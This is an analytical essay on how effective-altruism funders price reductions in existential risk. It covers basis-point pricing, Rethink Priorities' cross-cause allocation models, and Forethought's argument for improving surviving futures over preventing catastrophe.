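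The ambitious price rises when more money is available. Sempere based his range mainly on Open Philanthropy's wealth, which he put at around $10 billion. The Anthropic co-founders have since pledged much more. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price, about three times its value in February 2026.

A new calculation requires assumptions about how much of this money will go to AI risk. If older donors have $10 billion for it and the co-founders give it a fifth of their pledge, or about $22 billion, the total is about $32 billion.

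The amount of risk is just as uncertain. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if it progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progressed slowly. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This differs from an existential catastrophe, but the two figures are useful illustrations.

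| Money | Risk | Ambitious price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion, near the middle of Sempere's range | 16% | $4.4 million |
| $32 billion | 25% | $13 million |
| $32 billion | 16% | $20 million |
| $32 billion | 10% | $32 million |
| $32 billion | 2% | $160 million |
| $14.5 billion, if the co-founders' shares lose 80% of their value | 16% | $9 million |

With the risk unchanged at 16%, the extra money raises the ambitious price from $4.4 million to $20 million. A project that costs $15 million per basis point would therefore meet the new standard but not the old one. With a risk of 10%, the ambitious price exceeds the research benchmark's old median of $26.7 million, but that benchmark should have risen too. If returns are logarithmic, a sixfold rise in the field's spending would raise it to about $160 million.

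The table also shows that funders who are more worried about AI should offer less for each basis point. They have the same budget and more risk to remove, so they should expect to find better opportunities. Two funders with equal budgets and different forecasts should therefore offer different prices, which makes a single price for the whole movement harder to defend.

None of the new money is certain. The co-founders have not promised all of it to AI risk, and according to KSL, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Money that nobody can spend in time should not raise the price of a basis point of risk reduction.

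### Problems with the basis point

Even people who use the unit regularly can misread it. A reader of Zhang's proposal asked whether "0.01%" meant 0.01 percentage points or a hundredth of a percent of the existing risk. If the risk is 20%, the second is only a fifth of a basis point. Sempere makes a larger error in converting a Rethink Priorities example, a 0.6% reduction for $8 billion to $20 billion, into $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the reduction is 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points, the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The error makes a project that looks worse than the research benchmark seem like one a donor should eagerly fund.

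A more serious problem is that nobody can observe a basis point of risk reduction. If a project lowers the risk from 16% to 15.99% and no catastrophe follows, nothing shows that the project worked. People can therefore disagree widely about what a basis point costs, with no evidence to settle the question. A reader of SoGive's earlier post thought that work to slow down AI could easily remove a basis point for $1 million. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, which relies partly on guesses, lists expected giving of about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. That amount would remove 18 percentage points of risk at $1 million per basis point, but less than two basis points at SoGive's old standard of $1 billion.

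Strict price limits worsen the effect of errors in the estimates. Suppose 100 projects all actually cost $200 million per basis point, but many of the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A funder with a limit of $27 million will approve only projects that appear to cost $20 million, and it will be wrong about every one of them. This is the optimiser's curse, which means that the options that look best tend to be overestimated. Zhang replied that intuitive judgements suffer from the same bias without anyone noticing, and that later funders can correct mistakes made with seed money. That is a good defence of small first grants, but a much weaker one of commitments of $100 million or more.

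The calculation also assumes that AI safety work has reduced the risk at all. Sempere notes that people from the rationality community, which overlaps with effective altruism, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the success of these companies attracted less careful imitators. The research benchmark includes only the possible benefits. Suppose the field spent $800 million, with a 70% chance that it removed 30 basis points of risk and a 30% chance that it added 50. The expected reduction is 21 − 15, or 6 basis points, and the price per basis point rises from $27 million to $133 million. If the possible harm were 70 basis points, the expected reduction would be zero and there would be no meaningful price.

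Sempere suggests that donors could choose work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, or accept some chance of doing harm. He also argues that AI now gets so much attention that safety work can hardly draw more people into building it. This is plausible for publicity, but not for research that makes AI systems more useful as well as safer. Zhang's proposed fund would mostly have avoided AI, because he thought it too unclear whether the field was raising or lowering the risk. On that view, the basis point is least useful as a measure for AI, the risk that receives most of the money.

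Finally, the number of basis points that a project removes depends on how large the other risks to humanity are. Suppose a project eliminates a 1% risk of a catastrophic pandemic. If there are no other risks, the chance of survival rises from 99% to 100%, a gain of 100 basis points. If humanity also faces an independent 99% risk from AI, the chance of survival rises only from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of one basis point. At $27 million per basis point, the same project is worth $2.7 billion in the first case and $27 million in the second.

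A reader of Zhang's proposal recommended measuring the proportional increase in the chance of survival instead, which is about 1% in both cases. This would let people who disagree about AI use the same figure for the pandemic project. But preventing a pandemic protects less of the future if AI will probably destroy it anyway, so a funder has to consider the other risks when deciding what to pay. The choice of measure makes little difference when those risks are moderate. If they add up to 20%, the project removes 80 basis points instead of 100, but if they add up to 90%, it removes only 10.

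## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause models: dividing money among moral views

A price per basis point helps a funder compare two ways of reducing existential risk, but it is less useful to a donor choosing between AI safety, better conditions for hens and malaria nets. That choice also depends on how much a hen's suffering matters, whether distant generations count, and how willing the donor is to back projects with a small chance of success. Rethink Priorities has built two models for this wider choice. The first, from 2023, estimates how much welfare a project produces and how uncertain the estimate is. The second, from 2026, uses disagreements about values to divide real donations.

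### A simulated AI project

The 2023 model compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the years of healthy human life, or their equivalent, gained per $1,000. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result, to see how widely the results vary. Rethink Priorities used 150,000 draws. The model also picks at random whether a project succeeds. If a campaign has a 30% chance of failure, the model records no benefit in about 30% of the draws, instead of taking 30% off the benefit in all of them. Both methods give the same average, but the first lets donors who want to avoid failures see them in the results.

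The model includes a placeholder project on AI misalignment that has a 97.3% chance of no effect. Any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good and 30% likely to be harmful.

| Result | Chance | Expected number of draws out of 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 97.3% | 145,950 |
| Lowers the risk | 1.89% | 2,835 |
| Raises the risk | 0.81% | 1,215 |

If the good and harmful effects are equally large, the possible harm cancels 43% of the expected benefit. The chances of each effect are default settings that users can change, and nobody has measured them.

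Even in draws where the work has an effect, the outcome is often the same, because humanity would have survived the coming decades anyway. In the few that remain, the result depends mainly on when humanity eventually dies out and how fast it spreads into space before then. By default, the model stops counting after 1,000 years. If the user allows a much longer future, 150,000 draws are too few to show whether existential risk work does good or harm on average. The average switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilises only after billions of draws.

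More computing power would solve that problem, but it wouldn't change the fact that the model picks each input independently, although some may be connected. For example, if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread fastest, they destroy the most valuable futures, and their expected value could be hugely negative. Rethink Priorities knows of no particular reason to expect this, but such a connection, if overlooked, could reverse the result.

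The Rethink Priorities example that Sempere misconverted is the developers' figure for a very large AI effort, $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The cost would be higher if the 0.6-point reduction is what the effort achieves when it succeeds, rather than an average that includes failures.

### Rules for donors who dislike long shots

Someone who maximises expected value does not mind a 97.3% chance of achieving nothing. Many donors do mind, and Rethink Priorities has studied three kinds of risk aversion that they might have:

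- Avoiding the worst: giving extra weight to the worst states of the world, whoever causes them.
- Difference-making risk aversion: giving extra weight to the chance that one's own action does harm or achieves nothing.
- Ambiguity aversion: being especially cautious when the probabilities themselves are poorly known.

The 2026 model adds a fourth attitude, upside scepticism, which gives little or no weight to a project's very best outcomes.

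A made-up example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose three grants cost the same. The AI grant could prevent or cause a catastrophe that destroys 10,000 units of welfare, with the chances given in the table above. A cage-free campaign, which presses companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, has a 60% chance of gaining 100 units. Bednets are certain to gain 20 units.

| Rule | AI grant | Cage-free campaign | Bednets |
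|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 108 | 60 | 20 |
| Avoiding the worst: a catastrophe counts three times as much | 324 | 60 | 20 |
| Difference-making: harm that the grant causes counts double | 27 | 60 | 20 |
| Ambiguity aversion: use the lowest plausible chance of success | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Upside scepticism: drop the best 2.5% of outcomes and average the rest | −83 | 59 | 20 |

For ambiguity aversion, the example assumes that the AI grant could be as likely to do harm as good, and that the campaign's chance of success could be as low as 40%.

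The AI grant comes first under the first two rules, second under the third, and last under the other two. It does well under avoiding the worst because it makes a catastrophe less likely on balance. Difference-making counts against it, and makes it worse than doing nothing if harm counts more than 2.33 times as much as benefit (70 ÷ 30). Upside scepticism counts against it most, because all the benefit lies in the best 1.89% of outcomes, which the rule discards, leaving only the harm. Knowing that a donor is "risk-averse" is therefore not enough to tell whether they should support AI safety.

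The actual models gave similar results. In 2023, existential risk projects had the highest expected value over the long term, followed by the best animal welfare projects and then leading global health charities. But Rethink Priorities found that cage-free campaigns remained cost-effective under nearly all the reasonable types and levels of risk aversion it considered. Animal work therefore tends to rank first when a donor becomes more wary of failure or harm.

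The case for cage-free campaigns depends on leaving out indirect effects. Vasco Grilo, who has commented on the models at length, points out that hens outside cages need a different amount of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and therefore the number of ants and termites in the soil. If those insects matter even slightly, the effect on them could outweigh the effect on hens, and nobody knows whether the effect on the insects is good or bad. A donor who is very averse to doing harm might then prefer to do nothing. Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, replied that the model excludes such effects because there is no framework yet for treating them consistently across all interventions.

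### Worldview diversification and the moral parliament

Which risk rule to use is partly a question of values, as is how much animals or future people count. Data cannot settle such questions, so a donor may remain unsure about them. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and donors can act on it in two main ways.

One approach is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. The donor scores each option on every moral view, multiplies the scores by the probability that each view is correct, and picks the option with the highest total. This method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, pools all the views into one, and MacAskill is among the philosophers who have defended it. The difficulty is that the views need a common scale, and a view on which the stakes are astronomical can outweigh all the others even if it is very unlikely to be true. This is a form of fanaticism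 that comes from improbable moral views instead of improbable outcomes.

The other way is to give each view a share of the decision, as in Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification, which Karnofsky set out in 2016. A worldview is a bundle of moral views, factual beliefs and attitudes to risk. Open Philanthropy would put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, instead of backing only the most likely one. One argument for this is that a very large funder faces diminishing returns. The first $100 million spent on a neglected worldview may do far more good, by that worldview's standards, than the last $100 million spent on a favoured one.

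Bostrom, working with Ord, had proposed a more general version in 2009. In this moral parliament, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates with 10% of the seats can't dictate the outcome, but they may win on the issues they care about most by conceding on others.

One formal model of such bargaining is Nash bargaining. For each possible division of the money, it raises each worldview's gain to the power of that worldview's credence (the probability the donor gives it) and multiplies the results together. It then selects the division with the highest product. If one worldview has 80% credence and values only fund A, and another has 20% and values only fund B, the product is x⁰·⁸ × (1 − x)⁰·², where x is A's share. This is highest when x is 0.8. Multiplying one worldview's gains by a trillion would multiply every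 product by the same factor and leave the chosen division unchanged, so a worldview doesn't get a larger share just because its stakes are larger.

Bargaining between worldviews can also achieve more by each one's standards than dividing the money between them. Suppose $10 million is available and two worldviews are equally likely. Each $1 million given to fund A produces 10 units of value by the first worldview's standards and none by the second's. Fund B does the reverse, and fund C produces 8 units by both. If each worldview's $5 million share goes to the fund it rates highest, the result is worth 50 units by each worldview's standards. A bargain to put all the money into C would produce 80 units by each.

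### From scores to an allocation

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses the second model to divide them. It also launched the Donor Compass, a short online quiz that runs the model on the user's own assumptions. The model covers eight existing funds: two for global health, three for animal welfare, one for nuclear weapons, one for biosecurity, and one for AI (Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund).

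For each fund, researchers estimate how much good the next dollar does and how quickly that amount falls as the fund receives more money. They record each type of benefit, such as years of life saved or years of chicken suffering avoided, in a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. In the launch version, the periods ran from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years. The risk profiles range from plain expected value to rules that discount optimistic scenarios or give much more weight to harm.

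The model then applies 14 worldviews, each with a credence. A worldview sets the moral weight of each type of benefit, a weight from 0 to 1 for each time period, and a risk profile. For one type of benefit, the formula is:

Score = moral weight × the sum over the six periods of (benefit in the period × weight of the period)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* works through this calculation for GiveWell's fund and a worldview that cares only about humans. The fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first period, 910, 325 and 65 in the next three, and none after a century. The worldview's weights for those four periods are 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, so the years of life contribute about 12,900 to the score. Less illness and higher incomes bring the total to 20,024.

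In the same worldview, effects beyond 500 years get a tenth of their full weight. The second set of scores below differs only in its risk profile, which reduces the weight of outcomes above the 97.5th percentile. That weight is 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
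| Longview's nuclear weapons fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The AI fund does badly in both columns. With risk neutrality, it beats the health funds but scores only a tenth as much as biosecurity. With upside scepticism, it is about 50 times as harmful as either of the other catastrophic-risk funds. The gap between its two scores is the largest in the table, which suggests that AI work has both the largest possible benefits and the largest possible harms in the model. If so, its risk-neutral score is a small difference between two very large guesses, and modest changes to the assumed chance of backfire could move the fund to first place or below zero. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* home page says that the division among catastrophic-risk funds is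 less certain than the rest of the allocation, because it depends on how much existential risk each area poses.

Finally, the model turns the scores into an allocation. It hands out the budget in steps of $2 million, lowering each fund's score as it receives money. In a simplified example with steps of $10 million, the first $10 million under the risk-neutral worldview goes to biosecurity. Nuclear work then scores slightly higher, and after ten steps biosecurity has $60 million, nuclear work has $40 million and AI has nothing.

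The model also has to combine the worldviews into one allocation. At launch, it had nine methods for this, including pooling, splitting and Nash bargaining. It ran all nine and averaged the resulting allocations, weighting each by Rethink Priorities' confidence in the method. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says the organisation favours bargaining methods because they stop one extreme view from dominating the budget.

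### Pooling or splitting

Suppose a donor with $10 million gives 80% credence to the upside-sceptical worldview and 20% to the risk-neutral one. If the donor splits the money in proportion to these credences, $8 million goes to GiveWell, the best fund under the upside-sceptical worldview, and $2 million goes to Sentinel Bio, the best under the risk-neutral one.

Pooling averages the scores first:

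| Fund | 80% × sceptical score + 20% × neutral score |
|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.83 × 10³⁰ |
| GiveWell | 19,842 |
| Longview's AI fund | −2.15 × 10³¹ |

Sentinel Bio therefore gets the full $10 million, although the donor is 80% confident in a worldview on which its work does harm. On these scores, Sentinel Bio would still get everything if the donor were only 5% confident in risk neutrality. At 4%, its average is negative, and all the money goes to GiveWell. The AI fund's average is positive only if the donor is more than 96% confident in risk neutrality.

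Splitting the money works well when supporters of each worldview are indifferent to how the others spend their shares. It works less well when one worldview implies that the others' spending does harm, which is common in AI policy. Here, the sceptical worldview implies that the $2 million for Sentinel Bio does vastly more harm than the $8 million for GiveWell does good, so its supporters would rather the $2 million were destroyed than spent. Delegates in a parliament could at least try to avoid this by trading.

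### The published split

Rethink Priorities dated its launch allocation 18 May 2026 and based it on an assumed budget of $200 million. Readers discussing the launch cited two of the percentages, and the dollar amounts follow from the assumed budget:

| Recipient | Share | Amount out of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare, three funds | 46% | $92 million |
| Part of that for the EA Animal Welfare Fund | 13% | $26 million |
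| Global health and catastrophic risks, five funds | 54% | $108 million |

Longview's AI fund is one of five funds that share the 54%, so AI safety gets much less than it would from a funder that accepted Greaves and MacAskill's argument. Rethink Priorities gives three reasons for not putting everything into AI: many projects are speculative, people need help today, and even slight risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours spreading the money. The first reason is weak by itself, because expected value already accounts for a low chance of success. The third matters more, as the sceptical scores show.

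Animal welfare does well because the number of animals is huge, some projects help many of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than a fall in existential risk. But small changes in the moral weight given to invertebrates such as shrimp can shift a lot of money.

Rethink Priorities says that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible, and that it publishes a single one because a fund has to send each dollar somewhere. The allocation also depends on the assumed budget of $200 million. Maja Nenadov Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first payout was just over $700,000, about 0.35% of that. Rethink Priorities treats each donor as part of one "megadonor", so it splits small gifts the way it would split a very large sum. This makes sense if many others follow the same advice. If they don't, the best opportunities in each worldview's favourite fund are still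 available, and some of the money is going to second choices too early.

### Effects after 500 years

Clara Torres Latorre, a reader of the launch announcement, asked whether giving any weight to effects beyond 500 years would outweigh everything else. It can when the model uses a single worldview. In the human-focused example, the weight on that period would have to fall from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ before GiveWell matched the biosecurity fund. Nobody can judge whether a weight that small is right, so the only practical choice is between setting it to zero and letting effects beyond 500 years determine the ranking.

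Duffy agreed that the model can be very sensitive to this. Her main reply was that 14 worldviews share the decision. Five of them, with 30% of the credence, ignore everything after 100 years. She added that a weight above zero does not always favour work on catastrophic risk. If a very cautious donor gives the far future a weight of 1%, possible permanent damage to it also counts enormously, and the donor may avoid funds that could raise the risk. Her main reply answers the objection for methods that split the money, but it is weaker for pooling, where one worldview can still dominate, and for a Compass user who enters only one set of values.

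The far-future estimates also assume the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall if humanity survives. Duffy called this a weakness, since risk might stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly. She suggested adding other risk patterns and discounting effects more the further away they are in time, because forecasts get worse. Thorstad's work shows that adding other risk patterns could by itself remove most of the value of reducing risk today.

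Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a revised version of the model with separate settings for effects that fade over time and for cluelessness about whether effects are good or bad. This is an improvement, because donors no longer have to express doubts about forecasting as a lack of concern for future people. But each setting is still a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the effects. If a donor keeps only a thousandth of the biosecurity fund's score, about 10²⁸ remains.

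### The AI adjustment

The launch version also had a separate adjustment for AI, which confused some users. The Compass asked how much priority reducing existential risk from AI should receive over other causes, from 0% to 100%. An answer of 0% meant no extra adjustment, because the model already counted the benefits of AI safety elsewhere, but someone answering quickly could take it to mean that AI risk doesn't matter. An answer of 40% reduced the score of every fund outside AI by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would cut short or undo that fund's work. GiveWell's score, for example, would fall from 20,024 to 12,014.

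Davis, Rethink Priorities' co-founder, arrived at the default of 40 per cent by informally asking several people who worked on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and adding his own judgement. He called it an approximation and hoped to replace it with a proper survey.

He also said that raising the discount to 90% would not send much more money to AI, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. The example scores help to explain this, since AI's share is limited by the model's low scores for the AI fund itself. Under upside scepticism, the AI fund's score is negative, so GiveWell remains the better choice even after losing 90% of its value. Under risk neutrality, biosecurity's score starts at about ten times the AI fund's, so the discount has to exceed 90% before AI comes first.

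Chris Leong, another reader, doubted that all other causes deserved the same discount. He expected biosecurity specialists to adapt more easily than many animal welfare workers to a world transformed by AI. Davis thought this possible and said future versions might treat biosecurity differently. One reason was that some AI disasters could involve engineered diseases, in which case stockpiles of protective equipment would also reduce AI risk.

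The revised model replaces the single discount with a multiplier for each fund and handles extinction separately. A multiplier below 1 means AI makes a fund's work less effective, and one above 1 means AI helps, for instance by speeding up research. This is clearer and answers Leong's objection, but it requires guessing eight multipliers instead of one percentage.

### Where the inputs come from

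The model is meant to guide where the next dollar goes, but some of its inputs measure the average effect of a dollar. The Humane League, an animal charity, reported that it had freed two hens per dollar between 2015 and 2024. Duffy multiplied this by 6 to 15, because the charity's figure did not count the years by which its campaigns brought change forward. She then cut the result by 70%, a rough guess at how much less the next dollar achieves. Combining this with an outside evaluator's estimate gave about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. For GiveWell, the researchers used the average value of its 2025 grants. When Grilo objected, Duffy conceded that this may well overstate what another dollar would do, and planned to look into it before making more grants.

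Nick Laing, another commenter, worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, which could affect the many judgement calls in the model. Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, that the project's leader began in global health, and that critics should point to specific inputs they think are wrong. Publishing the assumptions makes this possible, and Grilo's correction is an example. But a figure for hens per dollar is much easier to check than the chance that an AI grant backfires.

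Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, which together run five of the eight funds. It discloses this and says it estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness independently. It has promised a detailed analysis of how much the allocation changes with each input.

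## Forethought: preventing catastrophe or improving the futures that survive it

Rethink Priorities models work on AI mainly as a way of changing the probability of a catastrophe. Forethought asks how much effort should go instead to improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the two aims are of broadly similar priority, although people who care about the far future have mostly worked on preventing catastrophe. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Phil Trammell, contains the model behind the argument.

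### Surviving and flourishing

The *Supplement* derives the model in three steps:

1. An action affects the years up to 2100 and everything after them. If longtermism is true, the later effects matter so much more that the model can ignore the earlier ones.
2. Humanity either survives this century or doesn't. If it doesn't, the future is worth roughly nothing. The expected value of the future is therefore the probability of survival multiplied by the value of the future given survival.
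3. That value depends partly on whether civilisation also survives later centuries. The model assumes that nobody can change this probability today, so it scales every option equally and drops out of the comparison.

This leaves:

Expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability that humanity survives this century. F (for "flourishing") is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of possible futures. "Surviving" means avoiding anything that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover by AI systems with worthless goals counts as a failure to survive even if people are still alive, while a stable but mediocre dictatorship lowers F, as do s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale).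 MacAskill and Trammell also assume that F is positive, because otherwise survival would be bad.

In the main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one.

| Change | New value of the future | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| S rises by one point | 81% × 10% = 8.1% | 0.1 |
| F rises by one point | 80% × 11% = 8.8% | 0.8 |
| The 20-point shortfall in S shrinks by 1% | 80.2% × 10% = 8.02% | 0.02 |
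| The 90-point shortfall in F shrinks by 1% | 80% × 10.9% = 8.72% | 0.72 |

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving (S), and a future in which it survives would achieve 10% of its potential value (F), then raising F by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising S by one point. Closing 1% of the gap between F and 100% is worth 36 times as much as closing 1% of the same gap for S. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the second comparison because it matches the usual definition of a problem's scale. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all the risk to survival.

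In general, the second ratio is S × (1 − F) ÷ (F × (1 − S)), and it varies greatly with S and F.

| S | F | Value of a point of F relative to a point of S | Value of a 1% cut in the shortfall of F relative to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher figures and settle on a ratio of about 100.

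A high ratio requires a low F, and much of *Better Futures* defends that assumption. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a small target and that future people may not aim for it. They think the target is small partly because a future's value may be the product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds and what they do with the resources of space. If there are ten such factors and a civilisation gets each 80% right, its future is worth about 11% of the best (0.8¹⁰). That future could still seem like paradise to us, as today's rich countries might have seemed to medieval peasants.

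The ratio also depends on how good the best feasible future is. If someone decides that this future is ten times better than they had thought, and changes no other belief, F falls from 10% to 1% and the ratio rises from 36 to 396. But a given project then closes only an eleventh as large a share of the shortfall in F, which exactly cancels the increase. The scale of the problem is therefore little help in deciding where to spend money without an estimate of how much of the shortfall a project can close.

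### Worlds that need saving

MacAskill and Trammell add that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably in a bad state. They illustrate this with an example of two equally likely worlds.

| | Well-run world | Badly run world |
|---|---|---|
| F | 19% | 1% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
| Share of all catastrophes | 5% | 95% |

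The average F is 10% and the average risk is 20%. Now suppose that a project succeeds in preventing a catastrophe. The probability that this happened in the badly run world is (50% × 38%) ÷ 20%, or 95%. The expected F is then 95% × 1% + 5% × 19%, or 1.9%. A point of S is worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be worth, and the ratio of 36 rises to almost 190. (The model defines F as the value given survival, which is more likely in the well-run world. On that definition, F starts at 12%, so the fall is slightly larger.)

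This works only if the same failings make the world both dangerous and disappointing. If the risk were 20% in both worlds, preventing a catastrophe would be no evidence of which world we were in, and F would stay at 10%. MacAskill and Trammell give one reason why a more dangerous world might even have a better future if it avoids catastrophe. If AI algorithms can become far more efficient, a sudden takeover is more likely, but computers could also produce far more value if people kept control.

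A reader of MacAskill's launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, suggested that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. MacAskill replied that competition may be less useful after advanced AI, when every society can have rapid scientific progress. Another reader thought that the risk depends largely on how hard it is to align AI, which has little to do with how good the future would be. MacAskill answered that a well-run world would already have done the work needed to prevent catastrophe, so a project that made the difference was probably in a badly run one. That is plausible for cheap, obvious precautions, but less convincing if alignment is so difficult that even a well-run world would need more help.

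### Neglected but perhaps intractable

Forethought guesses that work to improve the futures in which we survive (raising F) is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work to prevent catastrophe (raising S). Most people don't want to die, so demand for protection should grow as the dangers become more obvious. At the value the US government assigns to a life, avoiding a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans. Far fewer people care whether their distant descendants make a subtle moral mistake.

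Longtermists neglect this work too. In a comment on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community still devote 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour to AI safety as to work on AI-enabled concentration of power. This is one person's estimate, but the growth of Coefficient Giving's safety budget makes a large gap believable.

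MacAskill and Trammell also think that raising F is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so this roughly cancels the advantage in neglectedness. They call tractability their least certain estimate and the likeliest place for the whole argument to fail. Combining their ranges shows how little the three factors settle:

| Flourishing relative to survival | Least favourable | Middle | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
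| Scale | 1.9 | 100 | 9,801 |
| Neglectedness | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Tractability | 1/100 | 1/30 | 1/10 |
| Good done per extra dollar | 0.2 | 100 | 98,000 |

In the middle column, flourishing comes out ahead by a factor of 100, but MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark" as survival. Their caution is sensible, since the first two rows don't measure whether anyone knows how to do the work.

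Improving the futures that survive may be harder than preventing catastrophe. A company or foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment by itself, whereas rules on AI rights or outer space usually need legislation and perhaps international agreement. People may also resist changes that would benefit future beings at their own expense. Finally, the field may develop too slowly. AI safety took many years to build up, so similar work on flourishing looks more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

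The main reason for optimism is that AI safety once looked just as hopeless. MacAskill and Trammell were sceptical of it in the early days, when donors had almost nowhere to give. Research and new organisations then created practical projects to fund. However, a field can find ways to use money without making the future better. Sempere's estimate of how much risk AI safety work has removed ranges from almost nothing to two percentage points.

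MacAskill and Trammell also argue that tractability rarely varies as much as scale or neglectedness. If doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. A problem ten times more tractable would be almost solved after one doubling. Most problems that people can work on at all should therefore fall between these extremes. But people may be unable to work on some parts of the flourishing agenda, because nobody yet knows what progress on them would look like.

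### What Forethought would prioritise

The series and the launch post recommend five main areas of work:

- Preventing AI-enabled coups: stopping a small group from using AI to seize power without the cooperation of the many soldiers and officials it would otherwise need. Many people work against autocracy, but very few work on this route to it.
- AI character: choosing the values and personality of AI systems. Forethought wants advanced AI to have good values and reflect on them, as well as accept correction, so that the future might still be good even if people lost control.
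- AI rights: deciding what legal protection to give AI systems that may have experiences of their own.
- Space governance: deciding who may claim resources beyond Earth. Rules for asteroid mining, which governments may need soon, could become precedents for other star systems.
- Better collective decisions: building AI tools that help people reason, negotiate and govern.

*Better Futures* also favours measures that keep options open, such as making early agreements explicitly temporary.

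Even sympathetic experts do not give these areas equal priority. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a summit on existential security in February 2026, asking where a highly capable person should work. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, just above misaligned AI. AI's effect on reasoning and coordination tied for third with the governance of a world after human-level AI. AI character came sixth, AI wellbeing and rights seventh, and space governance last of nine. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Moorhouse, who works on space at Forethought, wrote in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026 that space should not become effective altruism's next big cause.

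There may also be few projects ready to fund. In 2025, MacAskill and Trammell advised many people to build up skills or savings until there were more opportunities, partly because Open Philanthropy would not want to fund many of these areas.

### If a takeover is likely

MacAskill accepted in the launch post that the argument fails for anyone who thinks an existential catastrophe is very likely. One reader objected that experts who study alignment closely become more pessimistic, and that a risk below 10% is not credible. Others doubted this because worried people are more likely to enter the field and stay in it. MacAskill noted in a reply on the LessWrong version of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the main example already assumes a 20% risk, slightly above his own estimate.

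The scale argument holds even at a much higher risk. If F is 10%, a 1% cut in the shortfall of F is worth six times as much as a 1% cut in the shortfall of S when the risk is 60%, and the two are equal when the risk is 90%. Survival has the advantage in scale only if S is lower than F. But when the two are equal, flourishing has no advantage in scale to offset its poor tractability, so someone who expects a takeover still has good reason to concentrate on preventing it.

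A critic with roughly that view, who put the risk at about 90%, responded to an earlier Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The critic argued that the paper's other concerns would probably never arise, because nobody has shown that people can control superintelligent AI. Moorhouse replied by comparing someone who puts the risk of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. All else equal, preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Other work matters if there is no takeover, so it is still 0.4 times as important to the first person as to the second (40% ÷ 99%).

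Moorhouse added that a crash on the way to a wedding would ruin it, but couples don't spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. The critic answered that crashes are rare, and that a better comparison was a partner about to leave on a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list expected to be fatal. Each analogy mainly restates its side's estimate of the risk. The critic's more important claim was that only a halt to building superintelligence would work. If so, a funder should support a moratorium, and how the remaining money is split matters little.

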